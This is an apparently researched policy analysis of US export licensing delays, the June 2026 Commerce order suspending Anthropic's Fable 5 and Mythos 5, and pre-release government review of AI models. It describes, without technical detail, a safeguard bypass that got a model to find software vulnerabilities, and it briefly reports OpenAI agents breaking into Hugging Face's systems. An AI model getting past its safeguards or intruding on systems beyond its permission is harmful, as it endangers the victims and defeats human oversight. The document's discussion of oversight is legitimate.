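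BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year under the new policy. But in July 2026 the head of BIS still described exports as minimal. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the United States had licensed more buyers but that deliveries were negligible.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from the H200, which is one of the Hopper chips. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

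Chinese buyers needed permission from Beijing as well as Washington. Washington had approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was restricting imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, puts the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000 and the number obtained by several large internet companies at about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia had booked all those chips as sales in that quarter, the price would have been at most $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of an H200's normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

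### How an application moves through the agencies

Companies file licence applications through a BIS website. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sets out the official timetable. BIS has nine calendar days for a first review, after which it may refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. GAO, the audit office of Congress, identifies these departments as Defense, Energy and State.

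If the departments disagree, the application goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must resolve the case or refer it to the President within 90 days of receiving the application. The 90-day period pauses only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

Missing the deadline for deciding an application has no automatic consequence. The application is not approved by default, and the applicant cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a court to order a decision.

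### Processing times and staff

The official average processing time is well inside the deadline. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Critics, including Warren and the US-China Business Council in *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), compare this with 38 days in 2023 but leave out 2024, when the average was already 60 days. So nearly all of the slowdown in the official figures happened before Trump returned to office.

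However, the average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose it decides 90 routine applications in 40 days each and sets 10 difficult ones aside. The average will be 40 days no matter how long those 10 wait.

Company surveys include some of the waiting that this average leaves out. CSIS surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Among those who answered the question, 56% said their reviews averaged more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. These figures show that some large chip companies wait far longer than 62 days, but they do not describe the typical application, because trade associations distributed the survey and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. Some companies in the Business Council's August 2026 survey had applications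 pending for one to two years.

The total number of pending applications is not public. In August 2025, while Nvidia's H20 applications were waiting, officials told Reuters that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Warren has asked BIS how many applications it received and how many it processed. The drop in processed applications, from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, may partly reflect fewer filings rather than a backlog. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that companies had filed 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024.

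BIS has lost experienced people. Its workforce had shrunk by 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to the TTNews report. At least 15 licensing officers had left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licences, and ten of the 12 most senior posts in the licensing and rule-writing division had changed hands since the start of 2025. BIS got a 23% budget increase for 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement jobs. The staffing problem predates these departures. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), GAO found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, even though its workload had grown greatly.

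### When a licence requirement becomes a ban or a formality

Under the regulations, the under secretary decides appeals and has no defined role in ordinary applications, but Kessler has taken a much larger role. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, at an agency that handles more than a hundred a day. When companies complained about delays, he told them to call him to get a licence approved. One current and two former employees said in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) that he was screening all applications himself for fear of a wrong decision.

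The administration's defenders see this as proper scrutiny. A White House spokesman said the days of rubber-stamping were over, and the person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. But the process is little more than a formality for a company that can get a licence by phoning the under secretary, while companies that cannot get through may wait months. Several firms told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

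An indefinite delay can block a sale to China without a refusal. Multiple companies in the CSIS survey believed that BIS was holding their China applications at the final stage until its leaders settled on a policy. Firms that named China as a primary export market reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, although the second group had only seven firms and Chinese cases may be harder to judge. While an application is on hold, the company has no decision to appeal. It could appeal a refusal, though the appeal would go to the under secretary.

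The Entity List is the clearest example of how much the office matters. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, only for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. The rate fell from about 130 a quarter to about five. Some exporters may have stopped applying, which would make BIS look stricter than it was, but they needed a licence to supply listed companies in both periods.

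A government that wants to keep chips from China may not mind licensing delays that have the same effect as refusals, but the same office also handles exports to allies. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Such sales need a licence only if the chip could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, according to the person familiar with BIS's operations.

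## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took about a day to halt two Anthropic models that people around the world were already using, whereas a chip exporter can wait months for BIS to decide a licence application. The department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, and the company complied the same evening. The government lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether export law applies when a foreigner queries a model on an American server.

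### Release, letter and shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

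Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that his company's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities when it should have refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow.

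Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence to provide either model anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, with penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) repeats that figure, but Anthropic's statement that night mentions no deadline.

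A "foreign person" here is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so Anthropic would have had to know every user's immigration status, which it could not reliably check in real time. Licences would not have solved this quickly, because BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year and Anthropic counted Fable 5's users in the hundreds of millions. The company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whose use the letter did not restrict. Its older models stayed online.

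### The government's case and Anthropic's objections

Officials gave several reasons for the order. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly after he refused. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

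Each reason implies a different end point for the order. Anthropic could fix a bypass, but it could do little about the state of the government's computers. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the licence requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

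The government still had a serious argument. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 made the same underlying model available to the public, and somebody got past part of its protection within two days. If the protection had failed, attackers could have used the model during the weeks it would have taken to write a rule. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

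Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the letter. The company complained that the government had given it no specific details of the threat and only verbal evidence of a bypass. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that recalling every developer's models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

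Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every model it tested could do that too. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from something they could already get from a Chinese supplier. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only one report. A better bypass might have given access to much more, and Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find one eventually.

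Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, testifying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown over weak safeguards, but we have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and a tester could consider the safeguards strong and the model still too dangerous to export.

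Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. He said review was not required, because the departments that review licence applications do not have to sign off on is-informed letters.

Many people suspected the order had another motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's own measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but that case did not concern the export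 order.

### How the order ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

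With the list, Anthropic had to check only whether a customer was approved and could ignore the nationality of each user. The exemption for its own staff also mattered. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the first letter might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and those requests then go to an older model.

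Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and send them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
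- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates bypasses by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much skill an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Officials and the company had no agreed scale in June, so their dispute over severity became a dispute over whether the model should be available at all.

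Some of these commitments extended testing that Anthropic already did with the government. An executive order of 2 June had made such testing voluntary, but Anthropic promised more of it while its newest models were offline. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the executive order's path.

### Is a model a controlled item?

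Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows is-informed letters about military-intelligence risks.

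Both grounds require something export law can control, and the letter named the models themselves. Commerce had never treated a whole model as controlled technology, and even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights.

Information counts as "technology" only in relation to some other item. Blueprints for a missile engine qualify because the engine is a controlled item and nobody can build it without them. Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't specify what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is required for. The definition does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before models like these existed.

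Weights fit the law much better, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run a copy, so sending them to a foreign company looks like an ordinary technology transfer. But Fable 5's users never received the weights. Rozenshtein concludes that a control on weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and would have left the public service running.

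BIS could have taken a more conventional route. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical capabilities that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export classification system. Every developer would then know what was controlled, but BIS would have had to decide where to set the limit, which is hard to do in a day.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back text. BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as a service, not an export. Companies relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website after the June order.

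The rule on deemed exports has the same gap, because it depends on a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a prompt can cause a release. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code.

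The government could respond that the model's answers themselves reveal the model. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. The *Review* compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer one.

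Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that the controlled technology is the model's output. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for building controlled hacking software and sent them abroad, those instructions might count as technology, and the model would plainly have released them to the user. But this covers a small share of what people ask. To justify cutting off the user with the contract as well, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on facts the two sides disputed from the start. The *Review* adds that the letter did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help to build.

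In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill doesn't prove that, since legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. But BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing also suggests that it lacked the power, because the rule attached the duty to the chips.

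### A military-intelligence rule for every foreigner

Section 744.22 is aimed at the military intelligence of certain countries, but the June letter covered every foreign person, including civilians in Britain and any Canadian engineers at Anthropic. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

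Checking nationality is a poor way to catch someone who lies about it. A defender of the order could say that Anthropic cannot tell who is behind an account, so a Chinese intelligence officer might pose as a customer in Norway. But he might just as easily pose as a customer in Ohio, and the letter did not restrict customers there.

The ECRA ground names no countries, so it could support a wider order, but it has its own procedural difficulty. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler's explanation that is-informed letters need no interagency review answers that question for section 744.22, but not obviously for section 4817.

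Other laws would not have served the government much better. The *Review* considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. On the arguments published so far, the June order looks reasonably sound as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, but weak as applied to ordinary users, who were nearly everyone it affected.

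### Legion LegalTech v. United States

No judge ruled on the order's legality. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claims that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what ECRA and the emergency powers act allow. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

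The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, and the government remains free to issue another.

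### Why the order worked so quickly

The government took about a day to decide after Jassy's warning, compared with at least two months for Nvidia's H20 chip. The order became binding within hours. As with the chip letters, officials did not have to write a rule for a whole industry. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government failed because it had no trusted process for testing Amazon's claim and no milder remedy. He wants Congress to create an agency with both.

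Compliance was easy because Fable 5 was hosted on servers that Anthropic and American cloud companies controlled, which let Anthropic cut off every user at once. By contrast, an H100 in a Malaysian data centre keeps working whatever BIS tells Nvidia. BIS also did not need inspectors to check compliance, since anyone with an account could see that the model was gone.

Like Nvidia, Anthropic had a lot to lose by disobeying, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A letter like this would have achieved little against a developer in China. It would also have come too late for a model whose weights were already on the internet.

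The case is weaker evidence on whether the government can enforce a control that applies only to foreigners. Anthropic never tried to sort its users, so nobody learned how accurately it could have done so or how BIS would have caught its mistakes. The company could comply only by switching everything off, so Americans also lost access, though an export control could not have cut them off directly.

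### The cost to users and allies

Neither of Anthropic's statements gives a figure for its losses. The damage to customers depended on how quickly they had come to rely on a model that had been public for three days. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses that had built it into their work stopped mid-task. Users in allied countries generally had no contractual remedy. *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* (Thubron) reports Legion's statement that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Other customers could go back to Anthropic's older models or try a competitor's.

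The order also took away Mythos 5, the version meant for people who defend computer networks, because of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. That fear seems reasonable when one company's report could lead officials to shut down another company's product the next day.

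Allied governments got no exemption at first. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Some customers began looking at other suppliers.

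IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington was trying to deal with a safety problem, not targeting Europe. The order fell on foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Americans lost the models just as Europeans did. This reading of the motive is probably right, but a hospital in Manchester would still lose the service just as suddenly if Washington used export controls again.

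## Government examination of AI models before release in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary process for the government to examine AI models before release, but gave officials no power to block a launch. He issued it ten days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. By the end of June, OpenAI had held back its newest model at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right came to argue that the United States was in effect licensing AI models.

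### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a secret test and a voluntary programme to go with it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

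A developer can ask whether the voluntary programme covers a model it is still building. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait more than 30 days, because that period covers only the time before the partners get the model.

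Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's judgement (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. Before a model's release, however, the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test it.

Section 3(c) rules out using the programme as authority for a mandatory licence or any other compulsory clearance. Another clause preserves all of departments' existing legal powers, including BIS's power to send is-informed letters, so the order did not limit the export powers that the Commerce Department used ten days later. The order also gives developers no rights that they could enforce in court.

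An earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days. Sources disagree on whether this 90-day testing was mandatory (The Next Web, *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*) or voluntary (IAPP). In May, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that one of their concerns was that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

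### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on Saturday 1 August. On Monday a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that, or whether the classified benchmark was ready too.

On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory.

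People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. One source said the definition amounts to telling developers "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models and states that it doesn't restrict them after release.

During the 30-day review, the framework limits which employees can use the model. Developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until launch, so late submission makes sense, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the release.

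In September an official said the White House was still working with industry on how to implement the framework. Companies did not yet know how to approach the government about a model or who would review it. The framework remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The government has a good reason to keep a benchmark's prompts and scoring rules secret because, as Tillipman concedes, developers would soon game the benchmark if they knew them. But that doesn't justify hiding the kinds of capability that trigger a review or the steps that follow. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long had public thresholds even though the government's assessment methods stay classified. A chip designer can calculate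 a chip's total processing performance from its specifications and know whether exporting it requires a licence, but an AI developer has no similar way to learn whether its model is covered.

Secrecy may also keep companies out of the programme. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the programme. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected on behalf of the public, writing, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

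### GPT-5.6 and the claim that this is licensing

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, saying that officials had requested this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it bad news and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

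The public launch came about three weeks before the framework was due. OpenAI had agreed to a government request to hold the model back, but the government had published no criteria for doing so and no limit on how long the delay could last.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this, because Fable 5 was still offline worldwide on 26 June. But within days of the executive order, OpenAI had also promised the government early access to its models, so it may have been willing to cooperate anyway. That promise did not commit it to delaying a public launch, though, and Altman's message leaves little doubt that the government caused the delay.

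White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Altman said that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic welcomed it as an important step for American leadership in AI. Tillipman suggests that the companies had practical reasons for their support, since they could help write the terms of a voluntary programme and use their participation to argue against a compulsory one.

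Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by delaying one company's launch while letting a competitor go ahead. It doesn't claim that they have done either.

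In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. His statement strengthened the critics' case, because until then the administration could describe the June order as an emergency response to one faulty safeguard. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says that the statement could be seen as "jawboning", in which officials use threats to get commitments that companies would otherwise be free to refuse. Cato adds that there is no threshold for deciding when a company has broken these agreements.

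A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and punishes it if it doesn't. No federal law sets up such a system for releasing a model to Americans. But a large developer of closed models has good reason to wait for the government's approval, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict foreign nationals' access by letter within a day, and a company that cannot sort its users by nationality may then have to cut off everyone. Critics who say that government examination amounts to licensing are therefore largely right about these companies.

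But the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence useful to its holder. A chip exporter can apply for a licence and appeal a refusal. BIS has a timetable for deciding, although it often misses it. Once the exporter has a licence, it can usually rely on having permission to export. Anthropic, by contrast, had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, despite weeks of testing with the government.

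Most of the evidence comes from two cases in June, before the framework was complete. Since then OpenAI has released Astra, which Axios describes as the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold. Outsiders still depend largely on companies and leaks to learn what officials examined before a launch and whether they asked for changes. A developer refusing a request and releasing its model anyway would be a clearer test.

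### Pressure through government contracts

Besides export controls, the government can use its purchasing to put pressure on developers. The largest ones already sell to federal agencies and want more of that business. Tillipman argues that agencies could use their contracts to make the review compulsory without a licensing law.

An agency could begin by giving a bidder a higher score if its model had gone through the government's review. Later it could refuse bids from companies that had skipped the review. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, followed a similar path. It started as guidance for agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and eventually entered federal law.

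Contract terms can also reach a developer that never signs a federal contract. A consulting firm that sells the government a service built on another company's model may have to demand the same commitments from that company. The Energy Department already requires contractors to pass its clause on "unbiased AI" down to subcontractors at every level. When Tillipman wrote in June, passing down pre-release review terms in this way was still a prediction. Such terms would have little effect on a developer that had no federal customers and did not supply anyone who did.

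### Examining the developer

A review just before release cannot prevent harm a model causes earlier. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. To prevent such incidents, someone has to examine how a company trains, tests and uses its models internally.

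On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company commits to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to try to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. The accord also provides for an outside auditor and oversight by the company's board. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

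The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee should meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards for the audit.

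An outside auditor can find problems that a company's staff overlook or prefer not to report. But each company hires its own auditor, and the government has not named an agency to judge whether companies comply. If an auditor found a serious failure, the accord itself would not give the government power to stop the company from training or releasing a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded third-party evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model from training onward, so they might notice problems months before a 30-day review would begin. However, no federal law requires companies to admit them, so a company could restrict what they see or end the arrangement if it disliked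 their findings.

Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Michael is one of its three vice chairs. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due about 1 February 2027. The companies' boards have until the day before to hold their first reviews, so the report can include little about how well those reviews work.

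The Force's charter treats the industry as the primary manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It also calls for the Force to review how agencies learn of hacks and other incidents, and how they could respond better with their existing powers. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has rejected a pause in development and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms. But those laws mostly help after someone has been hurt, while an examination before release is meant to find the danger before that happens.

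### Bank examiners as a model

Some proposals for compulsory examination of AI developers borrow from bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept examiners inside the largest ones. These examiners read a bank's records, question its staff and check whether it has fixed the problems they found earlier, without waiting for it to launch a product or ask for help.

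| | Examiners at a national bank | Government reviewers of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | Depends on the developer's agreement |
| Records and staff | Can demand records and question officers under oath | No power under the order to demand either |
| Standards | Public rules, confidential ratings | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |
| Power to intervene | Can order a bank to end unsafe practices, and can seek fines | None under the order; BIS can restrict foreign access |
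| Challenge | A hearing, then the courts | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Funding | Fees paid by banks | Existing agency budgets |

An examiner with similar powers at an AI company could read training logs, internal test results and incident reports, and find out what the company does with a model before releasing it. But the examiner also needs to judge which of many problems is urgent, and to act on what it finds. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 even though Federal Reserve supervisors had warned it about weaknesses in how it managed risk.

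Congress would have to provide most of the missing powers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

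The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants officials to disclose its use and courts to be able to review it. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. That would prevent the indefinite delays that chip exporters face. But a dangerous model could be released because the reviewers had too few staff to finish in time, so the deadline would be safe only if the examiner were well funded.

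### Staff and tests

The government already has some capacity for this work. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its predecessor. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. A week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though its internal testing continued.

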